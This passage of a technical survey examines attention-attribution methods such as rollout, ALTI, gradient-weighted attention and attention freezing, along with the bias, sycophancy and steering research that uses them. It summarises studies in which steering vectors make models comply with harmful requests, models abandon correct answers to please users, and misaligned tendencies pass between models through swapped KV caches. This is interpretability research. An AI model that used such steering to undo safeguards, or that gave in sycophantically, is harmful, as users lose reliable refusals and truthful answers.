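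Grammar determines which word should matter, but a model might reach the right answer without relying on that word. In GPT-2 XL, however, the deciding words contributed less to the logit difference when the model preferred the wrong form, which suggests that the scores reflect the computation to some extent.

Using $M$ to divide each vector's contribution among tokens is still crude. If half of a vector comes from "upon", then "upon" gets half of everything that vector adds to the logit, even if the useful part came entirely from the other half. The shares in $M$ are never negative, so ALTI-Logit records the sign of what reaches the last position but misses any cancellation in earlier layers. It also doesn't assign the MLP blocks' effects on the logit to tokens, and leaves them as separate totals. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using it with other methods as a debugging tool.

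### Weighting attention by gradients

A different group of measures asks how sensitive the output is to each attention weight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, use the version

$$s_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ in the final layer and $y$ is the logit of the predicted class. The chain rule shows what this contains. A head's output is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $a_i$ is the dot product of $v_i$ with the gradient $g = \partial y / \partial o$. The score is therefore

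$$s_i = a_i\, (g \cdot v_i)$$

This measure includes the value vector, which rollout leaves out. The gradient specifies which output is being explained and whether the effect on it is positive or negative. It also accounts for later MLP blocks, as long as the change is small, because it passes through every block between the head and the output.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, a method for text-generating models that starts from the same product. It sets negative scores to zero, which removes every token that a head suppresses. It also replaces the attention weights with query–key scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the real weights concentrate on too few tokens. In the example "The nurse said that", the weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 would become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The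 resulting heat-map is smoother, but it describes weights that the model did not use.

Both measures label a position in an upper layer with the token that entered the model at that position, which ignores the mixing between tokens that rollout was designed to trace. Chefer and colleagues (2021) address this by combining attention gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score from the output back through each layer to the input. All of these methods have the saturation problem of gradients.

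| Does the measure include it? | Vector norms | ALTI | ALTI-Logit | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differences between heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a separate score per head |
| Sign | No | No | Partly | Yes, unless negative scores become zero |
| Target word | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MLP blocks | No | No | No | Later blocks only, for small changes |
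| Mixing in earlier layers (as in rollout) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These measures describe one run of the model and the attention weights in that run, so none of them shows how much attention would shift if a word in the prompt changed.

### Tests on single predictions

Lan and colleagues tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, where each answer is a phrase in a short passage. They first measured how highly each method ranked the words of the answer. Then they removed tokens from the prompt, once starting with those ranked most important and once with those ranked least important, and compared how well the model preserved its original response. A more faithful ranking should produce a larger difference between the two removals.

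| Method | Ranking of answer words | Difference in removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan, which alters the attention to each token | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation | 0.565 | 0.323 |

Rollout was barely better than chance at finding the answer. In the removal test it was clearly better than chance, but its difference was only about a quarter of AttnLRP's. AtMan found the answer much more often than rollout but did no better in the removal test, so finding the words a person would choose is a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness. Lan and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which scored 0.601 for finding the answer.

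One proposed explanation for rollout's result is that it adds up many weak signals over all paths. The collapse toward the first token is another likely cause, since Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and plain rollout fixes the mixing weight at 1/2. The attribution left for the other tokens then depends heavily on their positions.

Every method does worse on long prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence containing a password in irrelevant text and asked Llama-2-7B for the password. They measured the share of each method's scores that fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question. For rollout and some other methods, this share dropped steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens. The best existing method's share was 21% at 1,000 tokens and 7% at 4,000, compared with 7.5% and 1.9% if all tokens were scored equally.

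This count has weaknesses when applied to rollout. The instructions come first, so any weight that collapses onto the first token counts as correct. Thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant words can also add up to a large total, even if the password has the highest score.

The 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues is about detecting bias in news articles, not about bias in the model itself. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on 2,762 sentences from American news outlets. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias in the biased sentences, on average fewer than 2 of about 31 tokens. Chen and colleagues then measured how often each method ranked a marked token above an unmarked one, with 0.5 as chance.

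Across eight combinations of model and training method, rollout's average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Raw attention in the final layer averaged between 0.47 and 0.58, and gradient-weighted attention between 0.54 and 0.69. Chen and colleagues write that no method is consistently best, but gradient-weighted attention has the highest average in all eight combinations. Scores varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of up to about 0.3.

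Chen and colleagues' rollout figures may not show rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. Chen and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the layers from first to last, whereas Abnar and Zuidema's puts the last layer on the left. Matrix products depend on order, so if the software follows the printed formula, the row for the classification token is a different quantity. The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chen and colleagues did study faithfulness by patching the outputs of attention heads, but they used this to evaluate groups of heads, not the rollout scores. Their result is therefore good evidence against showing a journalist a rollout map as a list of biased words, but weak evidence about whether rollout reflects the classifier's computation.

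Comparing rollout with other explanation methods does not settle the matter either. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared rollout with five other methods for DistilBERT on five datasets and found rank correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But the other methods often disagreed with one another just as much. The correlations between LIME and DeepLIFT, two established methods, were between 0.003 and 0.15. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. This also weakens Abnar and Zuidema's case, which is based on correlations with gradients.

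Tests that change the input have a further trap. In one common design, the researcher keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score and measures how much the output changes. Huang and Chan point out that methods with higher average scores keep more of the text, which can make them look more faithful. Rollout scores sum to 1, so without rescaling the test would keep about one token of a 200-token prompt, while a method with an average score of 0.5 would keep 100. Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ that solves

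$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

for a prompt of $m$ tokens, so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$. They did not include rollout in their experiments. With the correction, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed the most important tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those tokens.

### The case for plain rollout

The best argument for plain rollout is that it traces how information moves through the model directly from the run that produced the output. It needs neither gradients nor altered inputs, so it avoids the weaknesses of both. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* develops this argument into the hypothesis that an explanation tends to be more faithful the closer it stays to the operations a model uses to reach its decision.

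The paper tests the idea on image classifiers that detect defects in silicon wafers. The researchers removed pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability of the predicted class. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Rollout did very well on this measure. The area was 0.21 for a vision transformer with rollout, and between 0.43 and 0.53 for three other models with Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image models.

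These figures compare different models as well as different explanations. On the same vision transformer, RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and runs the model 4,000 times, scored 0.09 against rollout's 0.22. Rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM disappeared when the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. On a second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects, rollout had the worst removal score of the four pairings, although its maps overlapped best with the real defects. *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports a worse result for rollout on models that combine images and text. In all three comparisons, removing image patches in rollout's order reduced the model's confidence less than removing them in order of raw attention.

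Routing can affect a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues gave a model three contradictory passwords, and it favoured the first. When they added a constant to the attention scores of the second password, its probability rose from about 14% to about 40% and the model's answer changed. But this experiment measures the effect of increasing attention to a token, whereas a rollout score describes how much attention the token already has. A sink already has a great deal of attention, and giving it more may change the answer only by taking weight away from other tokens.

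The argument from direct access is sound for the individual attention matrices, which the model does use, but much weaker for their product. The model never averages the weights of its heads, mixes them half and half with the identity matrix, or multiplies the results across layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* acknowledges this and claims only that rollout reads from the same operators that route information. Reading from these operators is enough to describe where attention goes with little compute, but explaining why the model produces "she" rather than "he" also requires the content that the heads carry and its effect on the two logits.

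## When behaviour changes and attention hardly does

A model's answer can change while its heads attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, or because a few attention weights moved by a few hundredths. In either case, a rollout map may look almost the same before and after. Simple algebra distinguishes these cases for a single head, but researchers have to intervene on the attention weights to distinguish them for a whole model.

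### How a head's output can change

Suppose a researcher runs a model twice and changes something between the runs, such as a word in the prompt. On the first run, a head gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, and its OV circuit turns that token into the vector $v_j$. On the second run, these have changed by $\Delta a_j$ and $\Delta v_j$. The head's output then changes by

$$\Delta o = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j}_{\text{weight term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{joint term}}$$

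Rollout registers only the changes in weights, $\Delta a_j$, so it misses the value term completely.

The effect on a decision is easiest to see with two tokens that each contribute a single number to a score. The head multiplies each number by that token's attention weight and adds the results, and the model answers "yes" if the score is positive.

| What changes | Attention weights | Pushes | Score |
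|---|---|---|---|
| One value | (0.7, 0.3) | (+1, −1) → (−1, −1) | 0.4 → −1 |
| The weights | (0.7, 0.3) → (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, −1) | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| The weights, slightly | (0.52, 0.48) → (0.49, 0.51) | (+1, −1) | 0.04 → −0.02 |
| One value and the weights | (0.7, 0.3) → (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, −1) → (−1, −1) | 0.4 → −1 |

Changing only the value flips the answer and leaves rollout exactly the same. A shift of 0.1 in the attention weights is visible in a heat-map, but the answer is still "yes". If the weights start from a nearly even split, a shift of only 0.03 flips the answer. A small change in attention may therefore still change the answer if the decision was already close.

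In the last row, the weight term is −0.2, the value term is −1.4 and the joint term is +0.2. The weights changed, but this did not affect the score, because both tokens now have the same value. A researcher can confirm this by holding the weights at (0.7, 0.3) while the value changes, which also gives a score of −1.

Attention freezing means rerunning a model under a changed condition while holding its attention weights fixed from the unchanged run. It turns the thought experiment that Elhage and colleagues used to separate QK from OV circuits into a measurement. Within a head, freezing the weights removes the weight and joint terms, leaving the value term. Freezing the values instead leaves only the weight term.

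The losses from the two kinds of freezing need not add up to 100%, because both remove the joint term. Suppose a head gives a token zero weight and the token's value is also zero. If a change in the prompt raises both, the whole effect is in the joint term, and either kind of freezing removes all of it.

### Freezing attention in a whole model

Hassid and colleagues had already overridden attention weights in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), but to test how much pretrained models rely on attention that adapts to the input. They replaced the models' attention matrices with ones that stayed constant across inputs, and expected performance to drop sharply if the models relied heavily on adaptive attention. This is a harsher test than freezing, which keeps the weights the model would normally give to the same text. A model might do badly with constant matrices because it needs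 to find "nurse" wherever it appears in a sentence, yet not need to attend any differently when "engineer" replaces "nurse".

A later paper, *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), describes models with 124 million parameters in which only a quarter of the heads had fixed patterns. Letting further training adjust those patterns changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01%. But the patterns ignore the content of the text in both versions, so this comparison does not show what the models lost by giving up ordinary attention in those heads.

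Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used freezing to study a change in behaviour. To change whether a model refuses a request, they added a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its residual stream from one layer. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They tested both directions on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, with 100 prompts of each kind.

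The freezing test runs the model twice for every word it generates. The first pass leaves out the vector and records the attention weights. The second pass includes the vector but uses the recorded weights in every layer, and the model's top prediction becomes the next word. Both passes receive the same text, including the words generated so far, so the test blocks the vector's influence on attention but not the text's. For example, once the model has written "I cannot", both passes can attend to those words.

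Cheng and colleagues compared this with three other interventions. In the first, they froze the value vectors by the same two-pass method, which blocks all of the steering vector's effects on them, including those that come through earlier layers. In the other two, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to either the value matrices or the MLP blocks, which blocks only its direct effect there. The table gives the loss of steering in percentage points, first on harmless prompts and then on harmful ones.

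| What the intervention blocks | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 3, 6 | 11, 15 | 5, 13 | 8.83 |
| All changes in value vectors | 57, 74 | 96, 60 | 47, 50 | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on value vectors | 35, 60 | 86, 38 | 17, 46 | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLP blocks | 29, 23 | 50, 76 | 60, 33 | 45.17 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average drop of 8.83% for attention weights, but the figures in their table are differences in percentage points. For example, the vector made Llama comply with 85% of harmful prompts when attention was normal and 70% when it was frozen. If the models without the vector refused every harmful request and no harmless one, freezing would remove about 10% of the vector's effect on average. That is still small, although the 15-point drop in Llama is unlikely to be noise.

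The fairest comparison is between freezing the attention weights and freezing the values, because both block indirect effects as well as direct ones. The values mattered about seven times as much. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate analysis, which used gradients to estimate how much each connection inside the models contributes to the steering. Most of the most important connections led to values, MLP blocks or the final output, and almost none led to queries or keys.

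The models still needed the heads to read from other positions, and blocking what the heads carried caused a 64-point drop. But the models mostly did not need the heads to change where they read. The test also does not measure how far the attention weights moved, and the last two-token example shows that they can move without affecting the answer.

### Why the weights mattered so little

Part of the result follows from adding the same vector at every position. If normalisation is ignored, the direct effect is to change every token's value vector by the same amount $d$. Attention weights always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0, and

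$$\sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j = d \sum_j a_j = d, \qquad \sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta v_j = d \sum_j \Delta a_j = 0$$

The head therefore adds $d$ to its output whichever positions it attends to. Cheng and colleagues derive the same result with a scaling factor for normalisation, and attribute about three-quarters of the loss from freezing the values to this direct effect, which could hardly have depended on the attention weights.

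Unlike a steering vector, a cue in a prompt enters at only a few positions. If "engineer" replaces "nurse" and a head gives that position a weight of 0.22, only 22% of the change in the value vector reaches the head's output. Raising the weight to 0.44 would double that share. The freezing result for steering vectors is therefore weak evidence about how much changes in attention matter when the prompt changes.

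How much a vector can change attention also depends on the layer where it is added. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning and found that one added at the second-to-last layer worked almost entirely through the MLP rather than attention. A vector added after the last layer cannot affect attention on the same pass. Their last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of opening words such as "To" and "Step", and starting the answer with those words by hand gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues added their vectors near the middle of the network, at layer 20 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B, so attention could have changed in many later heads. This makes the small loss from freezing more informative.

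A small loss is also easier to interpret than a large one. Freezing combines attention weights from one run with vectors from another, a state the model never reaches on its own. If steering had stopped working, this combination might have been the cause. Steering still mostly worked, so changes in the attention weights were mostly unnecessary for it.

Attention may still contribute when nothing is frozen. Cheng and colleagues count each response as a refusal or not, so if the value path alone pushes a model well past the point of refusing, any further effect from attention doesn't show in the count. Their experiment also covers only refusal, at one layer per model, and they say some findings may be unique to refusal.

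### When moving attention does change behaviour

A vector can also be built to work only through the attention weights. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, examine vectors added to a head's queries. Adding a vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ changes the score of each token $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $k_j$ is the token's key. The values in that head stay as they were. If $\delta_j$ is the same for every token, softmax cancels it and nothing happens, so the vector works only by favouring some tokens over others. The effect can be large. If a group of tokens has 0.8 of the weight and the vector lowers their scores by 1 relative to all the others, their share falls to about 0.60.

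Luo and colleagues found that attention heads usually concentrate on few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Steering moved weight away from these tokens, and the models got worse at unrelated tasks. In one example, a steered model generated an answer that described the price of a pizza as missing from a maths problem that included it.

They then removed the parts of the vector that shift attention away from the focus tokens, but only in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1-8B. A judge model rated corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 1 to 4. The other rows are percentages.

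| Measure | No vector | Vector in queries | Vector in queries, shifts limited | Vector in residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 2.79 |
| Truthfulness | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 76.8 |
| Maths problems | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 | 14.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 | 27.5 |

Limiting the shifts kept nearly all of the steering and undid most of the damage. This is good evidence that moving attention away from the focus tokens caused the damage. Luo and colleagues tried removing attention changes more broadly, but taking out directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation among keys also removed most of the steering. They suspect that the useful part of the vector shifts attention among the focus tokens, but have not tested this directly.

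The damage also grew as the text got longer. In a test where the model had to find a fact inserted among about 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 72.6% with the query vector, and to 88.2% with the shifts limited.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the vectors enter at different places. Freezing attention would remove the entire effect of a query vector, which acts only through attention. A vector in the residual stream can also change values and MLP inputs. The vectors may also differ in strength. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most steering, and a stronger vector shifts the attention scores further.

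The two groups also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering still worked with frozen attention, but not whether freezing protected other abilities. Luo and colleagues found that vectors in the residual stream damaged maths even more than vectors in the queries, but did not determine how much of that damage comes from attention. Freezing the attention weights in a model steered through the residual stream and testing its maths would help to answer this. If its maths recovered and the steering still worked, the changes in attention would be a harmful side effect, unnecessary for the intended behaviour.

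Changing attention can also switch how a model answers, without any steering vector. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can write out long reasoning or answer directly. Direct answers are triggered by adding four tokens to the end of the prompt that mark an empty stretch of reasoning. Using responses the models had already written, the researchers left the prompt unchanged but set all attention from the response to these four tokens to zero, then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1.

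The models' next-word probabilities moved 85% to 90% of the way to those of the reasoning mode. Blocking only the 5% of heads that attended most to the four tokens moved them 72% to 77% of the way, while blocking a random 5% moved them at most 6% of the way.

In this real case, a small change in attention has a large effect. About 90% of the heads gave the four tokens less than 1% of their weight, and only five to seven heads in each model gave them 10% or more. The largest model has 1,152 heads, so its average weight on the four tokens must have been below about 2.5%. A researcher who averaged over heads, as rollout does, could easily overlook the change.

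Zhu and colleagues also asked whether training acts through the same heads. They trained the models with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems in the direct mode, which shifted the models' internal activations toward the reasoning mode. They then ran the original 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the output of a single head with that of the same head in the trained model. Doing this for one head that attended strongly to the four tokens reproduced 44% of the shift. But a head's output depends on both its attention weights and its values, so the training may have changed either or both.

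### Freezing outputs and swapping stored vectors

"Freezing attention" can also mean freezing a head's output, which is a different test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report when their residual stream contained an added vector for a concept such as anger. In Gemma 2 9B, they added the vector at layer 28 and replaced the outputs of later attention blocks with those from a run without the vector.

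Across the three reported concepts, the detection score averaged 0.58 with the vector and 0.35 without it. Freezing the attention outputs in layers 29 and 30 lowered the average to 0.49, although it raised the score for fear. Freezing them in every layer from 29 to 41 lowered the average to 0.37, which removed about 89% of the vector's effect.

This is consistent with the 8.83 points in Cheng and colleagues' test, because freezing a head's output removes the weight term, the value term and the joint term together. The test shows that detection depends on attention blocks responding to the vector, but not whether they respond by attending to different positions or by passing on different content.

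The attention weights may matter more in this case because Fonseca Rivera and Africa normally add the vector only at the last token of the prompt. The causal mask leaves the keys and values at earlier positions unchanged, so a head's output at the last position can change only if its attention weights or the value vector at that position change. Freezing only the attention weights would show which of these matters.

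The closest thing to a freezing test for fine-tuning has a similar ambiguity. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had an ordinary model generate text from the cache of a fine-tuned version, and vice versa. They tested 12 kinds of fine-tuning on three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

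The cache was often enough to transfer a habit. With a fine-tuned model's cache, ordinary models answered in German or refused harmless requests, as the fine-tuned versions did. Harmful tendencies transferred in part. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave no misaligned answers on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the cache of a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned version itself gave them 7.2% of the time. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not transfer. Giving the fine-tuned models an ordinary model's cache removed most of their fine-tuned habits and tendencies.

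Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the markers around the user's message and especially the last token of the prompt. Fine-tuning seems to change what the model stores at these positions. A head could give such a token the same attention weight as before but receive different information from it, and rollout would not show this change.

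The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because Loos and Eberle swapped keys and values together, so later tokens may also have attended differently. Swapping only the keys or only the values would bring the experiment much closer to a freezing test. The findings may also depend on how the models were trained. The fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on the cache when learning rates were higher, or when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of adding small matrices to them.

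### A persona in a single token

A persona changes the prompt itself. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave small models multiple-choice questions and told them to answer as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "bad student". The prompts differed in only one word. For ten pairs of personas, they selected questions that a model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other. They then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

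In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 or the attention blocks in layers 9 to 11 helped the correct answer most. Patching the first MLP block at the persona word alone worked almost as well as patching it at every position. These early MLP blocks had no direct effect on the output, so later parts of the model must have carried the difference forward. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP blocks build a richer representation of the persona at the persona word's position, and that the middle attention layers then use it.

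On this account, the change starts with the content at one position, but attention then changes too. Several heads gave more attention to words for racial identities than to those for other personas. When Poonia and Jain replaced the early MLP outputs with those from a persona such as "good student", these heads' attention to the persona word fell sharply. An MLP block had changed the persona's vector, which changed how strongly later heads attended to it. A rollout map might show the difference in attention, but it would not show that the difference began in an MLP block.

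Even here, the attention result is hard to separate from the values. Poonia and Jain's measure of attention also depends on the size of the value vectors, so some of the fall may come from smaller values rather than smaller weights. The effect on answers was also small, with negative personas giving the correct answer a probability only 0.0027 lower on average than positive ones. The questions that change from right to wrong are therefore probably close decisions, like the two-token example with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, where a slight shift in either weights or values is enough to change the answer.

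Attention freezing could separate the two possibilities, because prompts that differ in one token have matching positions. A researcher could record the attention weights with "good student" and impose them on the run with "Asian student". If the answer still changed, the new content would be enough to change it without any change in where the heads attend. The same test would work for "nurse" and "engineer", or for a user who writes "I think it's B" in one prompt and "I think it's C" in another.

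Reusing attention weights from the original run is harder when only one of the two prompts has a cue. The added words have no weights in the original run, so the researcher has to choose some. Setting them to zero would stop every head from reading the cue, which removes its content along with any shift in attention. If the bias then disappeared, the researcher would know that the model had to read the cue, but not whether the cue also changed how the model attended to the rest of the prompt.

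## What attention studies have found about social and prompt-induced bias

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a change in a model's answer passes through one chosen part of the model. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies it to gender bias, examining components that include single neurons in the MLP blocks. The same method works for attention weights.

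Let $y(x, m)$ be the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" on prompt $x$, when the heads use the attention weights $m$. "The engineer said that" is $x_0$ and normally produces the weights $m_0$. "The nurse said that" is $x_1$ and produces $m_1$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = y(x_1, m_1) - y(x_0, m_0)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(x_1, m_0) - y(x_0, m_0), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = y(x_0, m_1) - y(x_0, m_0)$$

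The direct effect is measured by changing the word but keeping the old attention weights, as attention freezing does, and the indirect effect by keeping the old word but using the new word's weights. Suppose the gap is −1 for the engineer and 3 for the nurse, a total effect of 4. If the nurse prompt with the engineer's weights gives 2.5, the direct effect is 3.5. If the engineer prompt with the nurse's weights gives −0.8, the indirect effect is 0.2, so attention weights alone would account for 5% of the total effect. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both the word and the weights change.

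Six later studies of attention and bias do not perform this calculation. Two changed the attention weights, two changed the outputs of heads, and two only observed the weights.

### Scaling down attention to the preferred answer

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) introduces ATLAS, a method that reduces bias by shrinking attention weights. It is designed for prompts that mention two people and ask a question whose answer isn't in the text. For example, one prompt describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone.

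For each prompt, the researchers divide the probability of the model's preferred answer by the probability of the other. This bias ratio $b$ is 1 for a neutral model. They combine the ratios of $N$ prompts into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,1 - b_i}$$

A score of 1 means no preference, and a ratio of 2 on every prompt gives 0.37. Any preference counts as bias, so a model that always favoured the person mentioned first would also score badly, although that is position bias.

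To decide which layers to change, the researchers take the raw attention weight from the last token of the prompt to each person and average it over heads. These weights peak around the last third of the layers. The researchers then multiply the weights on the preferred answer by a factor between 0.01 and 1 in the three layers that attend to it most. They try up to 11 factors per layer and keep the one that brings the ratio closest to 1. They repeat this search for every prompt.

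Across three bias datasets, the score rose by an average of 0.31 for GPT-J, 0.19 for GPT-2 XL, 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for Llama 3. These gains average 0.20, less than the 0.28 in the paper's abstract. On questions about age, GPT-J's score rose from 0.31 to 0.75. The models' text stayed about as fluent as before.

Some improvement was almost certain, because the search picks the factors that give the best ratio. The comparison between layers is more informative, since every set of layers went through the same search. In GPT-J, scaling the three top-ranked layers reduced bias more than scaling layers chosen at random or from the middle or bottom of the ranking. But part of this difference is arithmetic, because halving an attention weight of 0.2 lowers it by 0.1, while halving a weight of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.005. Scaling therefore has a larger effect in layers that attend more to a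 word, whether or not the preference began there.

The correction also does not show what causes the bias. A model that answers "the grandfather" probably copies the word from the prompt, so weakening attention to the word should make the answer less likely even if the preference came from value vectors or MLP blocks. Adiga and colleagues chose attention over the MLP blocks because its weights are easier to interpret, which is not evidence about where the bias arises.

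The ranking of layers also has a problem when a word spans several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "grandfather" into "grand" and "father", the researchers measure attention only to "grand". Under the causal mask, the vector at "grand" contains no information from "father", and "grandson" may well begin with the same token.

### Heads that attend to a user's doubt

Sycophancy is a form of prompt-induced bias in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of the facts. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions, then replied to each answer with polite doubt, such as "are you sure?". They counted how many correct answers the models then changed to wrong ones.

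They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each attention head to distinguish sycophantic from other responses. The most accurate probes came from a small group of heads in the middle layers. During generation, the researchers then pushed the outputs of these heads in the direction the probe associated with standing firm. They did the same with MLP blocks and the residual stream, and used random directions as a control.

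| What the researchers changed | Gemma-3 4B: correct answers abandoned | Llama 3.2 3B: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Head outputs, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Head outputs, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP outputs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

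Steering the attention heads reduced sycophancy most in both models. In Llama, though, steering in a random direction produced 9 points of the 26.7-point reduction, so about a third of the effect may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. In Gemma-3, MLP probes detected sycophancy with up to 97% accuracy, yet steering along their directions made it slightly more common, so an accurate probe does not necessarily provide a useful direction for steering.

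To learn what the sycophancy heads attend to, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes in Gemma-3 with the 32 least accurate. The first group attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user objects and the model replies with phrases like "My apologies". The second group spread its attention more evenly. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing the weight on the user's disagreement.

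Their experiment does not test this suggestion. They added a vector to the heads' outputs, which does not change those heads' attention weights. Attention in later heads may have changed, but they do not report measuring this. They also measured attention from the apology and the second answer onwards, when a sycophantic model has already started to give in. And they compared two groups of heads, so the result does not show that the same head attends more to the doubt when the model gives in than when it keeps its answer. The paper describes the attention patterns as a diagnostic correlation.

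### Attention to a suggested wrong answer

Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, tested an even simpler cue. They added sentences such as "I think the answer is (B)" to questions with two options. The cue lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about company finances from 74.6% to 51.9%. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about sport barely changed, falling from 82% to 81.3%.

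They also compared attention with and without the cue in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using an example question whose correct answer was A. They took the final layer's attention weights from the last prompt token, averaged them over heads, and added up the weights on every "A" token and every "B" token.

| Share of attention | Vicuna, no cue | Vicuna, cue for B | Mistral, no cue | Mistral, cue for B |
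|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens "A" | 0.66% | 0.44% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| All tokens "B" | 1.12% | 2.02% | 0.07% | 2.31% |

Attention to "B" rose as the answer moved to B, but the cue itself contains a "B", which adds a term to the biased prompt's total. If the original prompt had one "B" and the added one drew the same attention, the total would double without any change in how the model treats the option. Vicuna's total rose by a factor of 1.8 and Mistral's by a factor of 32. Mistral's increase is too large for simple double counting, but the added "B" may still account for nearly all of it.

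Without the cue, Vicuna already paid 1.7 times as much attention to "B" as to "A", although A was the correct answer and Sun and Kok describe the model as answering correctly in that case. So more attention to an option does not mean that the model will choose it. They did not intervene on the weights, so they found at most an association, and on very few prompts.

### Evening out attention between two sources

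An intervention on the weights gave a more precise result for format bias, the tendency to trust a claim more in one layout than in another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, gave ten models pairs of contradictory claims, each with its own evidence. The evidence came as plain text, a table, a Wikipedia-style infobox, or a knowledge graph, which lists facts as subject, relation and object.

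When the formats differed, only 3% to 24% of the models' answers mentioned both claims. Answers that supported only one claim tended to favor the one in text. These one-sided answers favored a table over text with matching facts 40% of the time, a knowledge graph 34% and an infobox 24%.

The researchers then measured raw attention to each source in Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When attention was more uneven, answers were less likely to mention both claims, with rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.54. However, 82% of one-sided answers favoured the source that received less attention.

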